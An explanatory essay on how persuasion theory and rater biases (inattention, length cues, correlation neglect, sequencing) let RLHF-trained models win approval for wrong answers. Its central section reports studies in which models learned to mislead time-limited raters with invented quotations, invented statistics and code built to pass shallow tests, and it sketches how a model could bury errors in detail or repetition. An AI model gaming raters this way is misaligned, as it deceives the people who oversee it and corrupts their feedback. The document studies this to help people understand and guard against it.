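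A rater who takes "I found no mistake" to mean "there is no mistake" approves all 165 answers in which she found none. That is 82.5% of all the answers, and her false positive rate is 75%. The answers weren't designed to mislead her, yet even a strategic sender could get at most 60% approved by a rater who reasons correctly.

Training can reduce the share of errors a rater catches, because few people check steps at random. Suppose eight of the steps are conspicuous, such as the opening assumptions and the final result, and the other 12 are routine algebra. The rater checks four of the eight and one of the 12. She still catches 25% of errors if they are equally likely to be in any step. But she catches half of the errors in the conspicuous steps and only 8% of those in the algebra, so 73% of the errors she misses are in the algebra. Training that rewards her approval therefore favours wrong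 answers with errors in the algebra. Once all the errors are there, the share she catches falls from 25% to 8%.

If the rater had chosen her five checks at random, she would still have caught 25% of the errors on average, wherever the model put them. No other way of choosing five checks does better against a model that adapts. The chances of checking each of the 20 steps must add up to five, so at least one step has a 25% chance or less of being checked, and the model can move its errors there.

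### How the option to check protects a rater

A rater who allows for what she hasn't checked can benefit from being able to check even if she never does. Suppose she earns 1 point for a correct verdict and can give up 0.3 points to find out for certain whether an answer is right. Checking always leaves her with 0.7 points, so she approves an answer unchecked only if she is at least 70% sure of it. A calculating sender whose answers are right 30% of the time then has to make sure that 70% of the answers that look convincing are correct. He gets 43% of his answers approved, compared with 60% if she couldn't check. She reaches the right verdict 87% of the time instead of 70%, and she never has to check.

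These figures match those for the judge who under-reacts to evidence, because both judges require a correct posterior of 0.7. The protection weakens as the fee for checking rises, and at a fee of 0.5 or more the sender is back to 60%.

Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, prove a more general version in which the receiver chooses how much to find out and pays more to learn more. The sender can always supply whatever the receiver would have looked up, so in equilibrium she looks nothing up. The possibility that she might still leaves the sender worse off, and it makes her better off when there are two states and two actions.

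In more complex decisions, making it easier for the receiver to do her own research can hurt both her and the sender. Matysková and Montes give the example of a sender and receiver who agree on the direction of a decision but not on how far to go. The receiver reacts more strongly to news than the sender would like, so he gives her less precise information to keep her from extreme choices. The easier her own research becomes, the less precise he makes his information, and the worse off she is.

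Dong Wei studied a receiver who can learn only what the sender makes available and has to spend effort to take it in. Her payoff can rise as attention takes more effort. When attention is nearly effortless, she will process almost anything, however little use it is to her, so the sender doesn't need to offer her much that is useful. In the extreme case, the judge in the original prosecutor example spends no effort on attention, and the investigation leaves her no better off than if she had ignored it.

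### Why a well-meaning sender may leave things out

All of these senders want approval. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) showed in *Attention Management* that a sender who only wants the receiver to decide well can also have reasons to withhold information. Like a teacher who wants good exam results, their sender cares about the quality of the receiver's decision but not the effort it takes. Telling the receiver everything is guaranteed to be best only when there are two possible states, and so a single issue to learn about. With more states, she might spend her effort on the wrong distinction, and withholding some information can redirect it.

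*Optimal Attention Management* works through the problem of a teacher whose student faces an exam. The correct answer to each question is true, false or uncertain, which count as 1, −1 and 0. The student can answer with any number between −1 and 1, and loses the square of the distance between his number and the correct one. Learning takes effort, for which he also loses a constant κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after learning.

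Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 0.8. If the teacher tells him everything, their formulas imply that he learns only whether each answer leans toward true or false, without distinguishing the uncertain ones. He writes 2/3 or −2/3 every time, with an average loss of 0.22. The teacher does better by presenting about 21% of the true answers and 21% of the false ones as uncertain. Hearing "uncertain" then raises his belief that the answer is uncertain from 1/3 to 0.71 instead of 1. This smaller change takes less effort to absorb, so he finds all three categories worth learning. He goes wrong only on the questions she misdescribed, and his average loss falls to 0.14.

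The teacher's best policy depends on how much he dislikes effort:

| cost of attention (κ), with equally common answers | best policy |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | tell the student everything |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | present some true and false answers as uncertain |
| 0.86 to 2 | present uncertain answers as true or false |
| above 2 | nothing she says will get his attention |

Presenting clear answers as uncertain leads to rare, large mistakes, while presenting uncertain answers as clear leads to smaller but more frequent ones. Lipnowski and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on trials, in which a judge can reduce sentencing errors by excluding some evidence before jurors choose what to examine.

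A well-meaning model has no reason to hide anything from a rater who only has to decide whether an answer is correct or incorrect. But if she has to weigh accuracy, safety and clarity together, the model might serve her better by leaving out minor points. A model that leaves out a caveat to focus her attention can produce the same answer as one that leaves it out to win her approval.

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, locate the effort elsewhere. Their receiver has to work to understand the sender's message, whereas the student works to learn about the state. They measure her effort by mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If S is the state, X the message and M what the receiver takes in, the cost is proportional to

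I(X; M) = I(S; M) + I(X; M | S)

The first term on the right is what she learns about the state. The second is the effort she spends on features of the message unrelated to the state. A message with more of these features therefore takes more effort to follow than a plain one, even if she would learn the same thing from both.

In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, an earlier presentation of the work, Bloedel and Segal (2019) ask whether a sender should give his boss all the details or just an executive summary. If she has to accept or reject projects that would gain or lose money, and they both want the same thing, he should describe the close calls exactly and label the rest only as clear acceptances or clear rejections. A project worth 3 then gets the same message as one worth 9. Misreading that message would cost her 6 on average, so she reads it more carefully than she would if she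 knew the project was worth 3.

They also identify two cases in which a well-meaning sender should disclose everything. In the first, there are only two possible states. In the second, the receiver has a fixed capacity for information and can't choose how much effort to make. Withholding information can't make her try harder, so the sender may as well let her choose what to look at. The argument for simplifying an answer is therefore weaker for a rater who always uses all her allotted time than for one who can stop early.

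### Detail as a distraction

According to Bloedel and Segal, a sender who wants approval regardless of the truth may instead distract the receiver with detailed information about the cases where they disagree. For example, an online shop that wants to sell everything disagrees with its customers only about the bad products. It can recommend the good products plainly and describe the bad ones in such varied detail that recognising them takes work, so some customers buy them by mistake. A language model could similarly write its correct answers simply and surround the errors in its wrong answers with accurate but tedious material.

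The sender has to give the receiver a reason to listen, and Bloedel and Segal find that he tends to reveal more when listening takes her more effort. With two states, he reveals more than he would if listening took her no effort. He also can't just recommend an action, because she would sometimes ignore the recommendation.

The receiver in their model approves good projects more often than bad ones, and the probability of approval rises smoothly as the evidence improves. This resembles the noisy rater with a rationality parameter β, except that the whole curve depends on what the sender chooses to provide. A β estimated from ratings of one model's answers might not describe the same rater after training has changed the answers, because she would have reason to read them differently.

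Requiring more disclosure doesn't necessarily help people with limited attention. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* describes how a firm required to disclose information may hide the important part among the rest, or make its product more complicated. Competition between firms for attention can also leave consumers less informed. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* shows that, with two senders, full information is not an equilibrium when attention takes little or no effort. Asking a rater to compare two answers therefore doesn't guarantee that either answer will contain all she needs to know.

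### Raters with three minutes and raters with ten

Shops and prosecutors plan their messages, but a model might learn to mislead people without being asked to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small open models with reinforcement learning, then asked people with limited time to judge the models' outputs. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

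In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of it in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

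Wen and colleagues trained the models with three different reward signals:

- a reward model for question answering, fitted to people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage
- a general reward model, fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers
- for programming, a simple rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem

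The programming rule was chosen to imitate the raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full set had about 34. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the raters themselves.

Wen and colleagues then compared ratings of 250 questions per task before and after reinforcement learning:

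| reward signal | change in approval | rating errors | false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in these rates can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

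The raters were still trying when they judged the trained model. The question-answering raters used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors when judging the trained model, as did more than 70% of the question-answering raters.

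The trained question-answering models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented plausible quotations and statistics, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model had learned to pass the kinds of tests that people write. In one case, its program passed every test the rater tried but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program had passed 58% of the full set, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. Wrong programs also became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely more on tests.

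Raters' confidence gives some idea of whether they allowed for what they hadn't checked. After the model was trained, the question-answering raters more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer. The programmers made most of their extra mistakes at 75% confidence, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. These figures aren't true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged raters from saying they were unsure.

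As a control, the researchers also trained models on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. They concluded that their training code worked and that the flawed reward signals had caused the misleading answers. They also tried to detect the misleading outputs from the models' internal activity. The method did little better than guessing, though it had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

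### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment and found serious problems in its code. They had set out to build on the experiment and noticed that their copies of the trained question-answering model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the model couldn't have known the answer to most questions. The task-specific reward model never received the story, only the question, the two options and the argument. It could learn what a convincing argument looked like but couldn't check one against the text. The general reward model didn't receive the story during reinforcement learning either. With this setup, a model that doesn't know the answer can earn a higher reward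 only by arguing better for a guess.

The control run could not have exposed this. It rewarded correct answers directly and made no use of a reward model.

Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. They used a newer language model that could read the whole story, gave the story to the reward model as well, and let the language model reason before it answered. After these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward.

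A further experiment kept the new model and the reasoning but went back to the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text clearly hurt accuracy a lot, but it can't fully explain the original result. The older model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed.

Their own evidence is incomplete. They didn't retrain the task-specific or programming models, although they found that the code had truncated about 30% of the programming problems. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept wrong answers from the repaired model. They accept that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they object to treating this experiment as evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF does so.

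Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories may have the same problem. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They described the experiment as a model organism, a system built to show a problem so that researchers can study it, and maintained that the deception was unintended.

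The point about computing power is reasonable, but the defence of the uninformed reward model is weak. A hurried rater can check a suspicious quotation against the passage, but the reward model had no access to the passage. The people whose judgments it learned from also weren't hurried, since they had been told to do their best without a time limit. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research had other help in testing an argument, and that the original paper didn't mention withholding the story.

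Despite all this, the human measurements are still valid. People did judge these answers, and they accepted many more of the wrong ones after the model was trained. The experiment therefore shows that if a reward signal favours convincing answers and can't detect false ones, training against it can produce answers that fool people who are short of time. These raters played no part in the model's training, so the model had learned something that worked on people as well as on the reward model.

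The increase of 24 percentage points in the false positive rate estimates the effect of a badly informed reward. It doesn't carry over to training in which the reward model can read the relevant text, where the effect hasn't been measured. The programming result is better supported, because the researchers openly designed that reward to be as superficial as their raters' tests. But they didn't have enough ratings to train a reward model, so they assumed that one trained on programmers' ratings would be equally superficial.

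### Length, presentation and an assured tone

A rater who can't check an answer may judge it by features that are quicker to assess, such as whether it agrees with her own opinion, how long it is, how tidily it is presented and how certain it sounds.

Judging answers by a cue such as length can be sensible until training changes what the cue indicates. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and that 60% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones are right. A rater who approves only the long answers accepts 40% of the wrong ones. If training then makes every answer long but still only half are right, she accepts all the wrong ones. A rationally inattentive rater would realize that length was no longer useful if she were told that the model had changed.

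Length also makes errors harder to find, even for a rater who has no preference about length. If the 20-step derivation grows to 40 steps and she still has time to check only five, her chance of catching a single fault falls from 25% to 12.5%.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's published preference data and found a modest correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. Length alone would therefore account for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Some of this correlation may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete.

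The correlation grew when Wu made the data less reliable. Reversing the preferred answer in a random 10% of pairs raised it to 0.22, and reversing 30% raised it to 0.29. Random reversals don't favour long answers, so the reward model probably relied more on length because subtler patterns became harder to learn. If so, careless rating can produce a preference for length even when the raters' mistakes are unrelated to length.

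Optimization can then exaggerate the preference. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Prasann Singhal and others trained a language model against a reward model fitted to votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The language model produced long answers of lower quality. Wen and colleagues also cite Samia Kabir and others on people's tendency to approve flawed answers that are wordy, and Tom Hosking and others on the tendency to approve flawed answers that are assertive.

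An assured tone may sway raters, although a warm tone did not in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. An assertive answer implies that its writer has checked the facts, which is what a hurried rater needs to know. Invented statistics had the same appeal in Wen and colleagues' experiment. One rater accepted a wrong answer on the grounds that statistics in the article supported it, but the model had made them up.

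In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that a sender may gain by making his language simpler or more complicated without changing the information in it, or even by changing only the colour or font of a product description. This depends on the kind of effort that reading requires. If mutual information is the right measure of that effort, a change of font makes no difference. Presentation evidently mattered to the programming raters, who caught errors more easily in clearly structured programs. Good formatting can therefore help a rater check an answer, but it can also just make an unchecked answer look checked.

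### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

People can also be unaware of how little they took in. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other face and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, an effect the researchers called choice blindness.

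Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's data and picked the better response in each pair. On some trials, they then had to explain their choice with only one response on the screen. Four times per person, the screen showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

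Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants didn't point out any. One participant had chosen a response that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

People who don't object to a swapped response may still have noticed the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if participants wrote in their explanation that the response was the wrong one, but 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness during the experiment or afterwards. Some wrote explanations that fitted the response they had originally chosen. Nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end but hadn't mentioned it during the experiment. They may have suspected a fault in the website or thought it wasn't their place to complain.

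Wu argues that raters who stay silent corrupt the training data, but the experiment doesn't support a claim this strong. In ordinary RLHF nobody swaps the responses, and the rater's first choice goes into the data unchanged. A person can make a sound choice and forget the reasons for it a few seconds later. Choice blindness also doesn't push ratings in any particular direction, so it isn't the kind of systematic error that training would exploit.

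Participants agreed with the preferences already recorded in the data only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. This suggests that many of these choices had little basis. The responses were at most 500 characters long, so lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason.

The experiment most undermines the idea that written explanations show whether a rater has paid attention. When participants failed to report a swap, their explanations were as long as their genuine ones and took about the same time to write. A developer screening these explanations for careless raters would have had no obvious reason to reject them.

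## Repeated and sequential arguments

A rater who reads every word of an answer can still count the same reason more than once. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and one answer cites an expert who agrees with it. If right answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to have such support, the rater's confidence that the answer is right should rise from 30% to 46%. The answer also cites a newspaper and an encyclopedia, but both took the claim from the same expert, so her confidence should stay at 46%. If she treats the three sources as independent, she doubles the odds three times and ends up 77% sure.

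Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. A person who makes it can interpret each piece of evidence correctly and still go wrong when she combines them.

### Counting copies as new evidence

A receiver with correlation neglect knows how reliable each piece of evidence is on its own, but assumes that the pieces have nothing in common except the truth they point to. With two states, she computes

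odds held = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₘ

where each L is the likelihood ratio of one piece taken alone. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, give a version for any number of states:

belief in a state ∝ (product of the m beliefs that each piece alone would justify) / prior^(m − 1)

The formula divides by the prior because each of the m beliefs already includes it, and it should count only once.

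If all m pieces are copies of the same one, the receiver's odds become L^m × prior odds. This is Grether's rule with a = 1 and b = m, so the sender in effect chooses how strongly the receiver over-reacts. Correlation neglect has no distortion function because the same justified belief can lead to different held beliefs. Seeing a source once or seeing three copies of it justifies the same belief, 46%, but the receiver holds 46% in the first case and 77% in the second.

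The prosecutor can exploit this mistake by presenting one finding through several apparently independent witnesses. Under Levy and colleagues' solution for repeated signals, he implicates every guilty defendant and a share (3/7)^(1/m) of the innocent ones:

| copies of the finding (m) | innocent people convicted | conviction rate | just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
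| 3 | 75% | 83% | 47% |
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 36% |

With enough copies, the conviction rate approaches 100%. So does the approval rate of the rater whose model is right 30% of the time.

Correlation neglect can't hurt a sender who knows about it and controls the number of messages, because he can send just one, and the receiver then reasons correctly. But careless repetition can hurt a sender. For example, an honest answer that mentions the same caveat in three places may seem to have three separate weaknesses.

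### Fooling the receiver in both states

The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is. Levy and colleagues prove the stronger result that a sender can choose a different belief for the receiver to hold in each state. As the number of signals grows, the probability that the receiver's belief ends up as close as the sender likes to the chosen one approaches 1. The sender could even make the receiver confident of the wrong answer in every state.

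Their example of an "evil" sender can be adapted to rating. Half of a model's answers are right. The rater approves an answer if she is at least two thirds sure it is right, rejects it if she is at most one third sure, and otherwise asks for a second opinion. A saboteur wants her to approve the wrong answers and reject the right ones. He controls a group of checkers, who each report "right" or "wrong". She knows how accurate each checker is but doesn't know that he coordinates them.

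With one checker, the saboteur succeeds a third of the time. The person who receives the report acts on it only if the checker is accurate at least two thirds of the time, and then the report misleads her in the remaining third.

With two checkers who always give the same report, each needs to be only 58.6% accurate, because she counts the report twice. He now succeeds 41% of the time. This amplification comes from repetition, and more copies allow still less accurate reports. But he can never fool her as much as half the time with copies alone. She treats a unanimous "right" as evidence that an answer is right only if the checkers say it more often about right answers than about wrong ones. If they say "right" about 60% of the wrong answers, they must say it about more than 60% of the right ones, which leaves less than 40% of the right answers for them to call wrong.

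The saboteur gets past this limit by making the checkers disagree. Suppose there are three checkers, each accurate two thirds of the time. When an answer is right, all three say "right" half the time, and otherwise two say "wrong" and one says "right". When they disagree, the rater lets the "right" cancel one "wrong". With one "wrong" left, she gives the answer a one-third chance of being right and rejects it. The saboteur does the reverse for wrong answers, so he fools her half the time.

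With ten checkers who are each 60% accurate, he can fool her two thirds of the time. In those cases, six of them mislead her and four tell the truth, which leaves her about 69% sure of the wrong conclusion. In the other third, all ten tell the truth.

Levy and colleagues call this second ingredient negative correlation. The unanimous true reports give each checker a good record, and the saboteur uses it up by arranging narrow false majorities. In a 6–4 split, the four truthful reports help preserve that record. The saboteur needs weak checkers, since a checker who was never wrong could never join a false majority.

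| checkers | arrangement | accuracy of each | rater fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 66.7% | 33% |
| 2 | copies | 58.6% | 41% |
| 10 | copies | 51.7% | 48% |
| 3 | partly opposed | 66.7% | 50% |
| 10 | partly opposed | 60.0% | 67% |
| 100 | partly opposed | 52.9% | 89% |

The rows for ten copies and 100 checkers extend the original calculations. A rater who understood how the three or ten partly opposed checkers were arranged would never make a mistake, because the majority is wrong whenever the checkers disagree.

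### How realistic the assumptions are

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. The sender commits in advance to a plan for coordinating the signals, he can send as many as he likes, and the receiver never suspects that they are connected.

Of these assumptions, commitment is perhaps the easiest to accept for a trained model, because its behavior is already set when the rater reads its answer. But the rater must also know how reliable each piece of evidence is by itself, and nobody tells her this about the arguments in an answer. If she underestimates their reliability, repetition will have less effect.

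With the same construction, the saboteur would need about 14,000 checkers to fool her 99% of the time, far more than any answer could contain. A sender who only wants approval needs far fewer signals. Levy and colleagues show that repetition is enough for a sender who wants the same belief in every state, and in the earlier table two copies raise the conviction rate from 60% to 76%. Training that rewards approval resembles this second case, which is simpler and more worrying.

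Suspicion helps the rater, but how much depends on how she discounts repeats. If she gives each repeat half the weight of the original, ten copies count as five and a half, and a sender can still get 90% of the answers approved. If she instead halves the weight again with every repeat, even an endless series counts for less than two full copies, and he can't get more than 76% approved. Levy and colleagues leave partial awareness of correlation to other work, so these figures are only an extension of their formula.

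### Long answers that restate one point

A long answer can present the same consideration as a general principle, an example, and an expert's opinion. Raters would probably notice a sentence copied word for word, but they might mistake paraphrases for separate reasons. If they do, the theory suggests that training on their approval will favour answers that paraphrase the same point.

Levy and colleagues cite evidence that people neglect correlation in other settings, including laboratory experiments (one by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann) and a study of political opinions by Pietro Ortoleva and Erik Snowberg. Published tests of this in people who rate AI outputs are hard to find. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) saw longer and more formally structured answers as more complete and reliable, but they may have used length as a cue for quality without counting any argument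 twice.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by writing three equally long versions of the same answer. The first would give one reason and fill the remaining space with neutral background, the second would give that reason three times in different words, and the third would give three independent reasons. If raters trusted the second version more than the first, length couldn't explain the difference. Comparing the second version with the third would show how close repetition comes to having the same effect as new evidence.

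The closest measurements concern AI models, which now do much of the rating themselves. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models problems with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources. Each source issued three reports, each 65% reliable. The researchers varied how much the reports from one source shared their errors and included this information in the prompts, so every problem had an exact correct posterior.

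Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, but only one if they are copies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth 1.7 independent reports, and at 0.6 they are worth 1.3. A good judge therefore has to discount related reports according to how strongly their errors are correlated. Ignoring every report after the first is usually too large a discount.

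Shao and colleagues tested that harsh rule by telling the models to count each source once. The instruction brought Claude Haiku 5.5's answers closer to the correct posterior when the reports were copies, as we would expect if the model had been double counting, but made them worse when the errors were unrelated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 problems with unrelated errors, and their answers also became less accurate because they ignored useful evidence. These results don't show how often human raters double count.

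Developers can make the same mistake when they add up judges' votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the votes of ten AI judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

### When timing makes no difference

Correlation neglect has the same effect whatever order the evidence arrives in, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. The effect of some other mistakes depends on whether the evidence arrives all at once or in steps.

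Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, gives the example of someone waiting for a bus and wondering whether the service is good. Suppose she starts out 50% sure it is, and a minute without a bus is half as likely if the service is good as if it is bad. She follows the affine rule, with a weight of 0.5 on the correct posterior and 0.5 on her prior. If she learns all at once that no bus has come for two minutes, her belief falls to 35%. If she updates after each minute, it falls to 34%, because her second update starts from a belief that the first minute has already lowered.

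An updating rule is divisible if the final belief doesn't depend on how the person groups the evidence. Cripps shows that, under a few other conditions, every such rule is equivalent to converting the belief into a "shadow" belief, updating that by Bayes' rule, and converting the result back. Grether's rule is divisible if a = 1, whatever the value of b. Two pieces of evidence taken in turn then give posterior odds of L₁^b × L₂^b × prior odds, which equals (L₁ × L₂)^b × prior odds, the result of taking them together. If a is anything else, the person distorts her prior again at every step, so her final belief depends on the number of steps.

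Two papers that first appeared in 2025 apply this idea to persuasion. Kobayashi's *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) considers a sender who sends messages in sequence to a receiver who acts only at the end. If the receiver's updating rule is divisible, any sequence leads to the same beliefs as one combined message, so the sender can't gain by splitting it. Kobayashi also proves that if a rule isn't divisible, but has a distortion function and meets some regularity conditions, timing changes what the sender can achieve in at least one decision problem. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) contains a similar result.

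### When the number of steps matters

With a single investigation, the prosecutor can get the judge who neglects base rates (a = 1/2, b = 1) to convict up to 76% of defendants. If he first gives her a report that contains no information, her belief in guilt still rises from 30% to 40% under Grether's rule. When the real investigation follows, she discounts this new prior as well, and he can get 87% of defendants convicted.

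Kobayashi shows that splitting the investigation helps the prosecutor whenever a is below 1. If a is 1 or more, splitting makes no difference. An empty step can then move the judge's belief further from conviction, but the prosecutor can avoid this by presenting the whole investigation first, which leaves her belief at either zero or one half, neither of which an empty step changes.

Splitting a message can also hurt the sender. With one message, he could get 81% of answers approved by the demanding rater from earlier, who neglects base rates and whose model is right 70% of the time. If he has to use two steps, he can get at most 79% approved, because the extra step pulls her belief toward 50% and away from her 80% threshold.

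These results depend on the judge giving the base rate less weight after every report, even an uninformative one. Taken literally, the rule implies that the prosecutor could get nearly everyone convicted by presenting enough uninformative reports before the informative one. Kobayashi acknowledges that such extreme outcomes can seem unnatural. A judge may well overlook a base rate, but it is hard to see why uninformative reports would make her neglect it more.

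### Repeating evidence to a stubborn receiver

The affine rule avoids that problem if the fixed belief is the receiver's current prior, because a message with no information then leaves her belief unchanged. An extra step can't hurt the sender if he can leave it empty, and *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that it often helps him.

Repetition can persuade a receiver whom a single message can't. The conservative rater from the section on anchoring started with a 25% belief that an answer was right and approved at 60%. She puts a weight of 0.4 on the evidence, so conclusive proof that the answer is right raises her belief to only 55%. A second conclusive proof raises it to 73%, and she approves. Both she and an honest sender benefit. Azrieli and Das find more generally that if the sender and receiver want the same thing, repeated proof can bring the receiver's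 decisions as close as they like to those of someone with full information.

A sender who only wants approval can exploit the same stubbornness. In Azrieli and Das's version of the courtroom, 25% of defendants are guilty, and the judge puts a weight of 0.5 on the evidence. The prosecutor's best single investigation gets a third of the defendants convicted and proves the rest innocent. But the judge still thinks each cleared defendant has a 12.5% chance of being guilty, so the prosecutor can try again. If his next test would implicate every guilty person and one in 49 innocent people, she convicts anyone it implicates, which raises the conviction rate from 33.3% to 34.7%. More tests would raise it further, though Azrieli and Das prove that no sequence could take it above 62.5%.

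Sequences of messages also weaken the safeguard of rewarding a rater's average reported probability instead of her yes-or-no approval. As with a correct reasoner, no single message can raise a conservative rater's average belief, but a sequence can. Suppose half of the answers are right and her weight on evidence is 0.5. The sender proves to her whether each answer is right, and if it is, he proves it again. Her belief ends at 25% for wrong answers and 87.5% for right ones, an average of 56% instead of 50%. If he repeats the proof for right answers more times, the average approaches 62.5%. A model could do something similar by stating its doubts about an answer once and repeating the answer's strengths throughout a conversation.

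Even so, no sequence in this example can raise the conservative rater's average belief about the wrong answers above 50%, so her overall average can't exceed 75%. She understands how each message depends on earlier ones but updates too little. A rater with correlation neglect has no such ceiling because she misses the dependence that the sender is exploiting.

### How people update in steps

These timing results all assume that the receiver carries forward only her latest belief from earlier evidence. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) tested this by giving people four independent clues about a hidden state, one at a time, and asking for their belief after each. In a separate task, the same people started from a stated probability and received one clue.

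People reached more extreme beliefs in the sequence than when they started from the same probability and saw the same clue. The gap reached 15 percentage points, about the effect of one extra clue. Versions of Grether's rule that update step by step therefore fitted the answers poorly after the first clue. Sarnoff found signs that people judged the clues as a group.

The order of the clues made little difference to most participants. Between a quarter and a third over-reacted when the latest clue contradicted the others, and their beliefs were 25 to 57 points lower when the contrary clue came last than when it came earlier. A model would get higher ratings from people like these if it put its caveats before its strongest argument.

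Azrieli and Das show that the effect of a sequence of messages depends on how people update their beliefs. The sender gains nothing from splitting his message if the receiver reasons correctly throughout and distorts only her final belief. But if each update pulls her back toward her original prior instead of her latest belief, repeated proof may never fully convince her. Sarnoff's participants followed neither pattern exactly, so it is hard to predict how much a model could gain from timing alone.

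## How training turns a rating bias into model behaviour

The senders of persuasion theory work out how to exploit a receiver's mistakes. Training could have the same result without anyone working anything out, provided that four things are true:

1. Many raters make the same mistake in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it.
2. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that cause the mistake.
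3. The language model is able to write such answers.
4. Optimization favours them over answers that deserve a high score.

Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, and a high score has the same effect whether it comes from a good explanation or a rater's mistake. All of this can therefore happen without the model having any knowledge of the bias or intent to mislead. But each of the four claims can fail, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

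### Shared errors survive averaging

If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, and raters err independently, a majority vote of three raters is right 65% of the time and a vote of 11 about 75%. But if a bias lowers that chance to 40%, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. A vote of three is then right 35% of the time, a vote of 11 about 25%, and a vote of 101 about 2%.

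Majority voting can increase the bias before training starts. Suppose 60% of ratings on a certain kind of answer pair favour the worse answer. A reward model fitted to the individual ratings scores that answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher than the better one. If the developer has 11 people vote on each pair and records only the winner, about 75% of the labels favour the worse answer, and the gap grows to 1.12 points.

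A bias can survive averaging even if raters don't all share it. Gonzalez-Fernandez found that people's updating errors come in widely varying combinations, and two people with confirmation bias can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. But averaging won't remove a bias that leans one way, on balance, for some recognisable kind of question. For example, raters who choose correctly 80% of the time overall may be right only 40% of the time about popular misconceptions.

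*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows that partial disagreement among annotators can give little protection against their average bias. In the experiment, each answer in pairs from a public dataset was signed with a first name typical of a woman or a man, and of a black or a white person. Sixty simulated annotators, each with a built-in preference for some names, voted on the pairs. On average they favoured black-coded names, but 20 of them had the opposite preference. An annotator with the average bias would have chosen the black-coded name about 76% of the time when nothing else differed. The disagreement reduced that name's share of the votes to 67%.

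The researchers trained models on these votes with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular, simpler method with the same goal as RLHF. DPO adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. After training, one small model signed with black-coded names 99% of the time, up from 52%.

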